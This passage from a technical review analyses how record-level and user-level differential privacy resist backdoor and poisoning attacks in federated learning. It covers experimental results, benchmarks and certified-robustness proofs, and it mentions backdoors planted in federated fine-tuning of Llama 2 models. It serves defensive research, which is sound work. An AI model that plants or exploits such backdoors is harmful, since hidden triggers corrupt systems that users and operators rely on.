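| EMNIST, $S=5$ | 37% | 16% | 38% ($z=1.0$) | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, $S=10$ | 26% | 14% | 8% ($z=1.4$) | about 6 |
| Reddit, $S=10$ | 60–70% | 55–60% | 39–50% ($z=1.0$) | 4 |

On EMNIST, the user-level noise made almost no difference to the attack. Attack success was 38% at ε = 8 and 6% at ε = 3, but the clipping threshold also dropped from 5 to 3 between those runs. Clipping without noise gave similar results, with attack success of 37% at a threshold of 5 and 7% at a threshold of 3. The paper's introduction compares its two private methods with clipping at a threshold of 5. It leaves out the result at a threshold of 3, where attack success was lower than the 10% for record-level privacy and accuracy was about 90%.

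The ratio from the previous section predicts this result. For an attacker who takes part in all 300 rounds, the ratio is $\sqrt{300}/z$, which is about 7 at $z = 2.5$ and 17 at $z = 1$. Noise of that size cannot mask the attacker's combined influence over so many rounds, so the threshold provides most of the protection.

The noise did help on CIFAR-10 and Reddit. The ratio doesn't explain why, since it is 12 or more there too. These backdoors may be more fragile than the white-pixel one, so general damage to the parameters may harm them more. Weak noise produced more than half of the improvement on CIFAR-10, but a smaller part of it on Reddit.

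The second row of the table is odd because the attack succeeded more than twice as often with the user-level noise on EMNIST as with the weak noise, even though the user-level noise was at least six times as large by the usual formula, $zS/m$. Heavy noise may have hindered the model in learning ordinary digits more than in learning the white pixel, as Razmi and colleagues suspected in their tests with patches. Or the server may have added less noise than the listed settings imply.

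The noise had a clearer benefit for privacy. Naseri and colleagues separately measured membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular example was in the training data. With four clients training on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), a malicious client that manipulated its updates guessed correctly 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Clipping reduced this only to 74% and weak differential privacy to 71%. Record-level differential privacy reduced it to 55% and user-level to 52%, but both also lowered the model's accuracy from 82% to just under 70%. An operator who also needs privacy therefore has more reason to accept the lost accuracy than one who cares only about backdoors.

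### Low attack success on models that work badly

Under record-level privacy, accuracy on EMNIST fell from 92% to 62%, a loss the paper's introduction describes as limited. (The text gives 62% in three places and 69% in one for the same setting.) Either figure is poor for recognising digits. Bu and colleagues' centralised classifier stayed above 96% on similar digits at a stricter ε, although the task is much harder for federated clients that have 100 images each and all add their own noise.

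The tweets are a worse case. The private models labelled 55% and 58% of them correctly, barely better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels. A classifier that inaccurate has little value even without a backdoor. Clipping alone kept the full 80% accuracy, but the attack succeeded more often than it did against the private models.

Poor accuracy also makes the success rates harder to interpret. A digit classifier that is 62% accurate and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong digits would read about 4% of non-zero digits as zero without any backdoor. Some of the remaining 10% success under record-level privacy may therefore be ordinary error. A weak tweet classifier could also label few "I feel great" tweets as negative because it leans towards the positive label. Naseri and colleagues don't report how often each private model gives the attacker's answer without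 an attack, the baseline needed to separate these effects.

Accuracy on Reddit fell by just three or four points, which Naseri and colleagues link to the large number of participants. However, accuracy was only 19% without differential privacy, so the private models lost roughly a fifth of their correct predictions. Each round also had fewer clients than on EMNIST, and the number of clients per round determines how far averaging reduces the noise.

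### Why equal ε does not make the comparison equal

Naseri and colleagues warn that the same ε means different things at the two levels. An EMNIST client holds 100 images, and the attacker marked all of its own images. By group privacy, a record-level ε of 3 for one image becomes 300 for the whole client, which is too large to guarantee anything.

A user-level ε of 3 covers all of one client's images, but it doesn't cover the attack in this test. The test has one attacker in every round of 24 clients, which random selection would produce on average if 100 of the 2,400 clients were malicious. For those 100 clients, group privacy also raises ε from 3 to 300. Neither guarantee therefore explains the fall in attack success from 88% to 10% or 6%, which is an observation about these particular attacks.

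The reported values of ε are also hard to reconcile with the settings. The looser user-level runs on EMNIST and CIFAR-10 both used $z = 1.0$ for 300 rounds, but the sampling rate was 1% on EMNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. The higher sampling rate should give a much larger ε. The approximation from the previous section gives about 0.8 for EMNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10 at δ = $10^{-5}$, but the reported values are 8 and 6. In the record-level runs on CIFAR-10, the noise fell by a factor of 50 between the stricter and the looser setting, while ε rose only from 2.5 to 7.

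The Reddit run raises a similar doubt about the noise. With $S = 10$, $z = 1.0$ and ten clients per round, the usual formula adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to every parameter. Across the model's ten million parameters, the noise in one round would have a total length of about 3,200, compared with at most 10 for the average of the clipped updates. It is hard to see how a model could still have 16% accuracy after 300 such rounds. The paper's pseudocode doesn't resolve this, because it divides $zS$ by the sampling rate instead of the number of clients per round, which would make the noise about 50,000 times larger.

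The most likely explanation is that the server added much less noise than a real user-level guarantee would require. If so, these runs are closer to weak differential privacy than their ε suggests, and a real guarantee would reduce accuracy more than the table shows. The comparison of thresholds on EMNIST would still hold, since clipping alone protected nearly as well as clipping with noise, however much noise the server added.

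A better comparison would test both methods at the same main-task accuracy and report attack success alongside the thresholds and noise. By that standard, Naseri's results favour user-level over record-level privacy, but usually by less than the CIFAR-10 example suggests.

### Larger numbers of attackers

Naseri and colleagues also ran tests with more malicious clients, for which they divided EMNIST among 100 clients with 2,400 images each. Every client took part in every round on EMNIST and CIFAR-10, while the server chose 100 clients per round on the other two datasets.

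The most direct comparison of the two levels is on CIFAR-10, with ten malicious clients out of 100. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 58% of the time. Record-level privacy reduced this to 36%, with 78% accuracy, and user-level privacy reduced it to 30%, with 79% accuracy. User-level privacy had only a small advantage in this test, and the attack kept more than half of its original success rate under both methods.

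On Reddit with 5% of users malicious, attack success was 56% to 63% under clipping, 52% to 59% under weak differential privacy and 45% to 53% under record-level privacy. The paper reports user-level privacy only at 10% malicious users, where attack success was 42% to 50%, down from 78% to 87% without a defence. User-level privacy therefore did at least as well as record-level privacy against twice as many attackers. On Sentiment140 with 30% of accounts malicious, attack success was about 35% under user-level privacy and 57% under weak differential privacy, but accuracy under user-level privacy was only about 60%.

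The EMNIST figures are harder to compare because they concern different numbers of attackers:

- With 10 malicious clients, user-level privacy reduced success from 67% to 20%, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.
- With 30, record-level privacy reduced success from 97% to 35%, and accuracy fell from 96% to 70%.
- With 50, clipping alone reduced success from 98% to 47%, and accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Adding weak noise brought success down to 42% and accuracy to 84%.

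Naseri and colleagues say that clipping and weak differential privacy significantly reduce accuracy when there are many attackers. On EMNIST, however, clipping reduced accuracy by five points when half the clients were malicious, while user-level privacy reduced it by 16 points when a tenth were malicious.

The privacy claims are weaker in these runs too. When every client takes part in every round, random selection no longer hides anyone's participation. The noise multiplier listed for ε = 3 on EMNIST is $z = 2.5$, but over 300 rounds it gives an ε of about 53 for one client. Keeping ε at 3 would require a multiplier of about 24.

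None of these attackers designed their backdoors to survive noise. They could, for example, have chosen rarer inputs or trained the backdoor to tolerate small parameter changes. In the record-level results above, they also clipped their gradients and added noise as the protocol required, and attackers who skip those steps do better. Naseri's success rates therefore measure the defences against fairly simple attacks, and a more careful attacker should do better. Li and colleagues, who cite Naseri's results among the evidence they dispute, later tested attackers adapted to record-level privacy.

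### Later tests

No later experiment seems to have repeated the comparison of both levels against the same backdoors. Several cover part of it.

Naseri's comparison changes both the privacy unit and where the noise is added. *PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) keeps the privacy unit at one record but moves the noise from the clients to the servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers, so neither server can read the update alone. The servers jointly check that the update's length is at most $S$, and each adds noise scaled to the record threshold $C$.

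As a result, $S$ no longer cancels from the attacker's ratio. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,zC$, and one malicious client can push by at most $S$, so its ratio in a single round is

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{2}\,zC}.$$

Lowering $S$ now shrinks the attacker's contribution both in absolute terms and relative to the noise. In tests with 100 clients and $S = 20$, a pixel backdoor on handwritten digits had no success with five malicious clients and succeeded less than 50% of the time with ten, while accuracy fell by only one point. On CIFAR-10, a semantic backdoor with three malicious clients succeeded less than 30% of the time at ε = 2.4. Smaller ε gave lower attack success on both datasets.

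When the clients added the noise at the same ε, four malicious clients on digits and one on CIFAR-10 achieved more than 80% backdoor success. That difference reflects both where the noise is added and the fact that the attackers in that arm skipped their own noise. Still, PRECAD shows that record-level privacy can resist backdoors much better when the system also limits each client's whole update.

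*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) varied the threshold and the noise in user-level training against a backdoor attack called FCBA. A lower threshold weakened the backdoor, while more noise reduced both attack success and main-task accuracy. These results agree with the earlier word-prediction tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, but the paper did not test record-level privacy. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) attacked three targets, including Naseri's record-level algorithm. The attacks greatly reduced overall accuracy, but the study did not test backdoors or user-level privacy.

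Benchmarks would be the natural place to replicate Naseri's experiments. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses similar datasets, including CIFAR-10, Reddit, Sentiment140 and handwritten characters sorted by writer. Its survey of defences includes weak differential privacy and noise added by clients, but not user-level training with a formal guarantee. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, compares 13 defences. They include clipping and weak differential privacy, but not user-level or record-level differential privacy with a formal guarantee.

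BackFed also gives reasons to be careful when comparing results across papers. Papers differ in whether attackers appear once, at fixed intervals or in every round, and in whether all malicious clients share the same poisoned dataset. Dao and colleagues found that sharing a dataset greatly affects how well attacks work and how long they last. Such a difference might explain why Naseri's undefended red-car attack reached 90% with one attacker among ten clients but only 58% with ten among 100, although the malicious share was the same. Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. Correcting one in A3FL, the trigger-optimising attack that Qin and colleagues used as a comparison, made the attack significantly less effective.

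#### Fine-tuning language models

There is even less evidence for federated fine-tuning, in which clients jointly adapt an existing language model. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors in this setting as underexplored. It tests five attacks on three models with about seven billion parameters each, using ten clients, up to four of them malicious, for 20 rounds. The existing defences it compares are FreqFed and FLAME, which includes clipping and some noise. Neither provides a user-level or record-level privacy guarantee.

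FLAME did little in these tests. When the backdoor was meant to make Llama 2 produce negative text, the five attacks succeeded 44% to 92% of the time without a defence and 49% to 88% with FLAME, and four of the five succeeded more often with FLAME. Chen and colleagues also measured how often the attacker's output appeared without the trigger, a baseline missing from Naseri's results. This baseline mattered most for attacks meant to make the model answer harmful requests. In one of these, the undefended Llama 2 complied with 48% of requests that contained the trigger and 44% of those that did not, so the trigger added very little.

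Noise large enough for privacy would be very hard to use in a group this small. The clients trained only a set of small added matrices, a method called LoRA, but these still had 16.8 million parameters. With ten clients per round and $z = 1$, user-level noise would have a length of about $410S$, while the average of the clipped updates could be at most $S$ long. A useful test of user-level privacy against backdoors would need many more clients per round or far fewer trainable parameters.

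*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) added noise to client updates while fine-tuning models with about eight billion parameters. The noise was light enough for training to converge, and the paper states that it is not a practical privacy defence. The attacker was the server rather than a client.

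## What a user-level guarantee proves about malicious clients

A user-level differential privacy guarantee applies to every possible attack by one client, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas experiments can only measure attacks that someone has run. Researchers have used this guarantee to derive certificates, which are proofs that no attack by up to a stated number of clients can change a given prediction or succeed beyond a stated level. User-level certificates hold however the malicious clients behave, provided the server is trusted.

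### The first bounds, for centralised training

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) was the first paper to derive such limits, for training on a single central dataset. Its attacker can change, add or delete up to $k$ training records and knows everything about the training except the random noise. A loss function $C$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. Because private training is random, the attacker can only try to lower the expected loss, written $J(D)$ for honest data and $J(D')$ for poisoned data.

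If the loss is never negative and δ is zero, then

$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D).$$

The proof treats the expected value of a non-negative quantity as the area under a curve whose height at each level $a$ is the probability that the quantity exceeds $a$. Each height is the probability that the trained model falls in a particular set, so changing one record can shrink it by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The area therefore shrinks by at most the same factor, and after $k$ records are changed one at a time, at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ of the original expected value remains. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker needs at least 7 records to halve the expected loss and 24 to cut it to a tenth, and cannot bring it to zero with any number of records.

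A positive δ weakens the result. If the loss is at most $\bar{C}$, the bound becomes

$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D) - \frac{1-e^{-k\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\,\bar{C},$$

which reaches zero after a finite number of records.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on private versions of two simple models, logistic regression and ridge regression. In a dataset of 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1, they poisoned between 20 and 100 records and made the model classify a small cluster of abnormal patients as normal. None of their attacks lowered the loss as far as the bound allows. This is unsurprising for the larger attacks, because at $k$ = 100 the bound allows the loss to fall to 0.005% of its original value. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the bound is loose because it ignores how a particular model learns.

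### Certifying a prediction

Xie and colleagues extended this work to federated learning, with whole clients as the unit, and added a certificate for individual predictions. A single private training run gives a random model, so they certify an average over runs. For an input $x$, let $F_c(D)$ be the model's confidence in class $c$, a number between 0 and 1, averaged over all the randomness in training. The prediction is the class with the highest average. Call it $A$, and call the runner-up $B$, when all clients are honest. The certificate for one malicious client follows in three steps:

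1. The averages obey the same inequality as the probabilities in the definition of differential privacy. By the area argument above, $F_c(D) \le e^{\varepsilon}F_c(D') + \delta$, and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.
2. The attacker can therefore lower the confidence in $A$ to no less than $(F_A - \delta)/e^{\varepsilon}$, and raise the confidence in any other class to no more than $e^{\varepsilon}F_B + \delta$.
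3. The prediction cannot change if the lowest possible value for $A$ is above the highest possible value for the others. Multiplying both sides by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and rearranging gives the condition
$$F_A > e^{2\varepsilon}F_B + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

For $k$ malicious clients, the group privacy formula supplies a larger ε and δ for the same argument. Solving the resulting condition for $k$ shows that the prediction is safe against any number of malicious clients below

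$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

For ε = 0.63, δ = 0.0029, and average confidences of 0.97 for $A$ and 0.03 for $B$, the formula gives $K \approx 2.7$, so the certificate covers two malicious clients. The table shows how the worst-case confidences for $A$ and $B$ approach each other and then cross as the number of malicious clients increases.

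| Malicious clients | Lowest possible confidence in $A$ | Highest possible confidence in $B$ | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | – |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.22 | No |

Even a model with confidences of 1 and 0 in every run would reach only $K \approx 4.5$, because δ limits the certificate. Here δ is large, at 0.0029, because Xie and colleagues had only 200 clients and followed a common rule that sets δ near $1/N^{1.1}$. With δ = $10^{-5}$ and the same ε, the maximum would be about 9, but the $K$ of the prediction in the table would rise only from 2.68 to 2.76. For predictions like this one, $K$ is close to $\ln(F_A/F_B)/2\varepsilon$, so only a smaller ε or a more confident model would raise it much.

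With only two classes, a simpler argument gives a better certificate. The two confidences add up to 1, so $A$ wins as long as $B$ stays below one half. The general formula assumes that $A$ falls to its lowest value while $B$ rises only to its own limit, which cannot both happen when they add up to 1. In the example, four malicious clients can raise $B$ to at most 0.41, so the same privacy guarantee covers four attackers instead of two. Xie and colleagues used the general formula even though their main experiments had two classes, so their results for those experiments understate what the guarantee proves.

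### Certifying a limit on the attack

The other certificate in Xie and colleagues adapts Ma's lower bound on the attacker's loss, counting malicious clients instead of poisoned records. For a backdoor, this loss is the model's average error on backdoored test inputs when the attacker's label counts as correct. Xie and colleagues also prove a corresponding upper bound, which limits how far malicious clients can raise the loss.

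The strength of the bound depends on how the loss is defined. Suppose a trigger works on 1% of inputs when all clients are honest, and take ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029 again. The loss can be the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails, which starts at 99%, or the share on which it succeeds, which starts at 1%. Both definitions are valid, but they give very different limits on attack success.

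| Malicious clients | Limit from the failure rate | Limit from the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 72% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 85% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 96% | 31% |
| 7 | 99% | none |
| 10 | none | none |

Bounding the success rate is the better choice for a rare outcome, at least against a few attackers, because multiplying a small number by $e^{\varepsilon}$ adds little to it, while dividing a large number by $e^{\varepsilon}$ subtracts a lot.

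In the experiments, a smaller ε always improved the bound on the attacker's loss, whereas the certificate for predictions was best at a moderate ε. Extra noise makes a model less sure of the right class, which brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer together and can cancel the benefit of a smaller ε for the certificate for predictions. The bound on the attacker's loss doesn't require the model to be right, because even a useless model that guesses at random doesn't reliably give the attacker's answer.

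Xie and colleagues tested how tight the bound is by comparing it with the loss under real attacks, including backdoors, backdoors split among several clients, and flipped labels. The bound was close to the measured loss when there were few attackers, and closer when attackers poisoned all of their data. It was further from the measured loss when there were more attackers. Multiplying the malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference to the measured loss, as expected, since the server clips them.

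### What the experiments certified

Xie and colleagues trained image classifiers on two digits from MNIST and two classes from CIFAR-10, and trained a model on Sentiment140 to classify tweets as positive or negative. At each of several noise levels, they retrained the model 1,000 times to estimate the average confidences. Their main measure was certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers a given number of attackers.

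| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0 or 1 | airplane or bird | positive or negative |
| Clients (per round) | 200 (20) | 200 (40) | 805 (10) |
| Rounds of training | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| ε that certified the most attackers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy at about that ε | 97.4% | 64.4% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy without privacy | 99.7% | 81.9% | 64.3% |

The most useful result was on MNIST, where the model was certified against up to about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total, with 97% accuracy. On the other two datasets, the setting that certified against the most attackers gave a poor model, and the tweet classifier did barely better than guessing. An operator could get better accuracy by accepting a certificate against fewer attackers. For two attackers on CIFAR-10, the best ε was 0.24, which gave 73% accuracy.

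Training also took very few rounds. Three were enough to tell 0 from 1, and one was enough on CIFAR-10 because the clients started from a network already trained, without privacy, on the similar CIFAR-100 dataset. Most federated models need hundreds of rounds or more, and each round adds to ε.

The MNIST accuracies show why a moderate ε is best. The next table is a rough check of this, with each model's accuracy standing in for its confidence on a typical picture in the formula for $K$.

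| ε | Accuracy on MNIST | Approximate $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 72.8% | 1.7 |
| 0.42 | 89.2% | 2.5 |
| 0.63 | 97.4% | 2.8 |
| 0.87 | 98.9% | 2.5 |
| 1.85 | 99.6% | 1.5 |
| 4.89 | 99.7% | 0.6 |

Above ε = 0.63, accuracy improves little, so $K$ falls as ε grows. Below 0.63, $K$ falls as ε shrinks, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of a smaller ε.

#### Clipping method and uneven data

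The certificate depends on ε and the model's confidence, regardless of which algorithm produced them, so it can be used to compare private training methods. At the same ε, Xie and colleagues compared clipping the whole update with clipping each layer separately, using either a fixed threshold or the median length as the threshold. Clipping the whole update at a fixed threshold certified robustness against the most attackers on MNIST, while median thresholds did best on CIFAR-10 and Sentiment140. The researchers acknowledge that computing a median without noise slightly violates the privacy guarantee, so the certificates for the median versions are not strict proofs.

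When data and classes were divided less evenly among clients, the method could certify robustness against fewer attackers. The best ε also changed. On MNIST it was 0.62 for evenly divided data, and 0.28 and 0.41 for two degrees of unevenness. Uneven data make the global model less accurate and therefore less confident. Phones and hospitals usually hold uneven data, so the results for evenly divided images are probably optimistic.

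#### Certified and measured accuracy

In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues ran four attacks against the private models. Two of the attacks optimise the malicious updates to do as much damage as possible. The table compares the certified accuracy with the lowest accuracy they measured under the four attacks.

| Malicious clients (of 200) | Certified, ε = 0.32 | Measured, ε = 0.32 | Certified, ε = 0.77 | Measured, ε = 0.77 |
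|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5% | 85.1% | 17.7% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 83.9% | 1.4% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 83.4% | 0% | 86.2% |
| 10 | 0% | 82.4% | 0% | 85.3% |

The certificate stops holding at about five attackers, although ten attackers did little damage in practice. Either much stronger attacks exist or the proven bound is far from tight. The two-class argument above shows that at least part of the gap comes from the proof.

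### What the certificates do not cover

#### Large numbers of clients

$K$ is an absolute number of clients. At confidences of 0.97 and 0.03, the formula requires $k\varepsilon$ to stay below about 1.7, so Gboard's recent ε of 4.7 would not certify such a prediction against even one malicious phone. Covering 1,000 phones out of ten million, or 0.01%, would require a per-phone ε of about 0.0017. In a very large service, the certificate is therefore of little use against the share of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

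$K$ also halves if the reported ε is for adding or removing a client and the attacker takes over existing clients, since each replacement counts as a removal and an addition. The guarantee in the earlier example would then cover one compromised client instead of two.

#### Harder tasks

More classes make certification harder because the model needs more information, and so less noise, to be accurate. When Xie and colleagues trained on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they had to use a larger ε to keep reasonable accuracy, and they could certify the model against relatively few attackers.

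#### Inputs with a trigger

Xie and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ordinary test inputs, where a backdoored model behaves normally anyway. The theorem also applies to inputs with a trigger, where it proves that the poisoned model predicts the same class as an honestly trained model would. But an operator can check this only for triggers it knows or can guess.

Two recent papers on centralised training address this problem. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise both during training and to the test input, so a single certificate covers both a limited number of changed training records and a limited change to the input. The trigger can be unknown, as long as it is small. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers a similar combination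 for classifiers that average over many random, noisy samples of the training data.

#### Correctness

The theorem proves that malicious clients cannot change a prediction, but the prediction may be wrong even without them. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correct predictions, which requires labelled test data. For a new input, the certificate shows only that the prediction would have been the same without the attackers.

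#### The cost of retraining

The certificate applies to an average over training runs, so it does not cover the predictions of a single trained model. Estimating that average requires training the model many times. Training it 1,000 times is feasible in a simulation with three rounds, but for a phone keyboard it would take 1,000 times the computation and communication of a single training run.

Each run also reuses the clients' data. By simple addition, 1,000 runs at ε = 0.63 give a total of ε = 630, which leaves the clients with no meaningful privacy. The proof still holds, because it needs only the ε of one run. An operator who wants both privacy and a certificate has to train fewer models and accept a less reliable estimate. In one CIFAR-10 example, Xie and colleagues used 70 models at ε = 0.145 each, for a total of 10.15, and certified predictions against about four attackers with 80%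 statistical confidence.

Even 1,000 runs leave some uncertainty, so for 99% statistical confidence the method lowers the estimate of $F_A$ and raises that of $F_B$ by 0.048 each. In the worked example, this reduces $K$ from 2.7 to 1.9, so the certificate covers one attacker instead of two.

### Certificates without a privacy guarantee

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already certified federated models against backdoors with a method that needs less computation but gives no privacy guarantee. The server averages the updates without clipping them individually, then clips the parameters of the whole global model to a maximum length and adds noise before the next round. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model, which vote on each input. The copies differ only in the noise added after training, so one training run is enough.

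The certificate's radius is the largest change to the attackers' training examples that provably cannot alter a prediction. The radius grows with the noise and with the margin of the vote. It shrinks when there are more attackers, when they poison a larger share of their data, or when they scale their updates by a larger factor. If all attackers are alike, doubling the scaling factor halves the radius. The attackers choose this factor, so an operator has to assume a limit on it. User-level training needs no such assumption because the server clips every update to the same maximum length.

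CRFL's proof also requires all the attackers to attack in the same single round and behave honestly afterwards. Later rounds dilute the attack because each one clips the model and adds noise. The speed of dilution depends on the ratio of the maximum length to the noise. Under the proof's formula, 100 rounds reduce the bound on the remaining difference to about 1% of its original value if the ratio is 2, but barely change it if the ratio is 5. In the experiments, extra rounds improved certified accuracy but did not increase the largest certified radius.

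The proof also assumes a convex loss function, which rules out ordinary neural networks, so the tests on handwritten characters and loan data used logistic regression. The CRFL paper argues that its method needs less noise than private training and so preserves more accuracy. That may hold for weak attacks, but *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a stronger backdoor attack, F3BA. Noise that stopped the attack in most rounds reduced the global model's main-task accuracy by nearly half.

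Voting can also provide certificates without noise. In the scheme that *CARVY-FL* (2026) builds on, the server divides the clients into groups, each group trains its own model, and the models vote. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's vote, at worst moving one vote from the right class to another. If 45 of 50 groups vote for the right class and five for another, 19 malicious clients cannot change the result, however they attack, which is many more than the private models above could certify. But each model is trained on only a fiftieth of the clients, and voting does not protect anyone's privacy.

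## What a record-level guarantee proves about poisoned examples

The certificates for malicious clients rely only on the definition of differential privacy and the group privacy formula, which both apply to any unit of data. Xie and colleagues therefore get a record-level version by letting $k$ count poisoned records instead of malicious clients. If training has a record-level (ε, δ) guarantee, fewer than $K$ poisoned records cannot change a prediction, and the limits on attack success hold for $k$ poisoned records. These records can all belong to one client or be spread over several.

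### The clients must follow the protocol

A trusted server enforces the user-level guarantee, but the record-level guarantee depends on the clients, because each one runs its own DP-SGD. Xie and colleagues assume that malicious clients can change their data in any way but must still draw batches at random, clip every gradient and add the full noise, as the prescribed training requires. The calculation of ε relies on random batches, so a client that put the same poisoned record into every batch would invalidate it.

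The record-level certificate therefore covers data poisoning but not model replacement or any other attack in which the client chooses its own update. Xie and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that clients follow the training protocol, because clients often run software that someone else wrote. In Google's system, for example, the phone's software receives a plan from the server and computes the update it specifies. The assumption holds for someone who types misleading text into an unmodified keyboard app, but not for someone who has modified the app.

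### How many poisoned records

Xie and colleagues ran their record-level experiments with ten clients, all active in every round, to imitate a group of organisations. On MNIST (classifying 0 or 1), they could certify the most poisoned records at an ε of about 0.36, where the model was 99.6% accurate. On CIFAR-10 (classifying airplane or bird), that ε was about 0.65, and accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 91.2% without differential privacy.

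The MNIST certificate covered up to about 12 poisoned records, but only for the pictures the model was surest about. By the formula for $K$, covering 12 records at these settings requires an average confidence in the wrong digit below about 0.0002. Confidences of 0.996 and 0.004, which are closer to the model's overall accuracy, give a certificate against seven records. On CIFAR-10, confidences of 0.81 and 0.19 would give a certificate against a single record.

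The limit on attack success also loosens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. Suppose a trigger works on 1% of inputs when no records are poisoned. At ε = 0.36, five poisoned records can raise this to at most 6%, and ten to at most 36%.

#### Comparing 12 records with 5 clients

Xie and colleagues also roughly compare the two levels on MNIST at ε ≈ 0.4. The record-level model could tolerate about 12 poisoned records, and the user-level model about 5 malicious clients, which they count as roughly 1,250 poisoned records.

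That last figure is too high for this experiment. It implies 250 images per client, but MNIST has only about 12,700 training images of 0s and 1s, or about 63 for each of 200 clients, so five clients would hold about 320. The figure of 250 may come from CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images would give each of 200 clients exactly that many. The count of five clients is also doubtful, since the paper elsewhere gives a maximum of about four, at ε = 0.63. Four clients would hold about 250 images, still more than 20 times 12.

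The table shows how much else differs between the two experiments, using the nearest ε that the paper lists for each.

| | User-level | Record-level |
|---|---|---|
| Clients (per round) | 200 (20) | 10 (10) |
| Images per client | about 63 | about 1,270 |
| ε | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| δ | 0.0029 | 0.00001 |
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 99.6% |
| Most attackers certified | about 5 clients | about 12 records |
| Share of all training images | 2.5% | 0.1% |

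The difference in δ explains most of the gap between 5 and 12. At ε = 0.4, even a perfectly confident model cannot have a $K$ above 6.4 if δ is 0.0029, or above 13.5 if δ is $10^{-5}$. These limits are the same for clients and records. With equal δ and equally confident models, the two certificates would cover the same number of units, but each unit in the client-level certificate would include all of a client's records.

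In practice the models would not be equally confident, because protecting a whole client takes more noise. The user-level model in this comparison misclassified about one picture in nine and the record-level model about one in 230. The comparison supports the claim that a user-level guarantee covers many more poisoned records than a record-level one at the same ε but makes the model considerably less accurate.

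### Better accounting for groups of records

Plain group privacy gives loose bounds when the group contains many records, so more recent certificates calculate the whole group's effect directly. Most of this work is on centralised training.

#### Rényi divergence

Rose and Oprea credit Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) with extending Ma's early bounds to individual predictions, in *Enhancing the Antidote*. The improvement came from a better group analysis of DP-SGD, based on Rényi divergence. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of trained models with and without the poisoned records. Their Rényi divergence of order α is

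$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order α measures a kind of average of how much likelier each model becomes, and it gives more weight to large increases as α grows. Adding the divergences of the training steps gives a bound for the whole run, which makes this method convenient for DP-SGD.

The group analysis treats $r$ poisoned records as a single record that enters each batch with probability $1-(1-p)^r$, the chance that at least one of them is included, where $p$ is the probability for one record. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, by Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, found an error in this analysis. The original theorem assumed that the group can shift the sum of gradients by at most one clipping threshold, but $r$ records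 can shift it by up to $r$ thresholds, so the published certificates overstated the guaranteed robustness.

Saxena and colleagues corrected the theorem by dividing the noise multiplier by $r$. The corrected bound is valid but pessimistic, because it treats every batch that contains any poisoned records as if it contained all of them. With 100 poisoned records among 50,000 and batches of 128, about 23% of batches contain at least one, and almost 90% of those contain exactly one.

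#### Privacy profiles

Saxena and colleagues' main method avoids this by using the probability of each possible number of poisoned records in a batch, as Ganesh's exact group accounting does. It also replaces the single pair (ε, δ) with a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. A training procedure satisfies infinitely many such pairs, and which one gives the best certificate depends on the prediction.

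Let $\delta_R(\varepsilon)$ be the profile for $R$ changed records. As before, $A$ is the predicted class and $B$ the runner-up, but $F_A$ and $F_B$ are now the shares of training runs that predict them. The prediction is safe if

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(F_A - \delta_R(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - F_B - \delta_R(\varepsilon)\big) > 1.$$

The left-hand term is the lowest value the attacker can push $A$ to. The other term is the lowest combined value of all classes except $B$, so subtracting it from 1 gives the highest possible value for $B$. If the two terms add up to more than 1, $A$ stays ahead. With only two classes, the terms are equal and the condition is that $A$ must stay above one half. Xie's general formula leaves out this better two-class argument.

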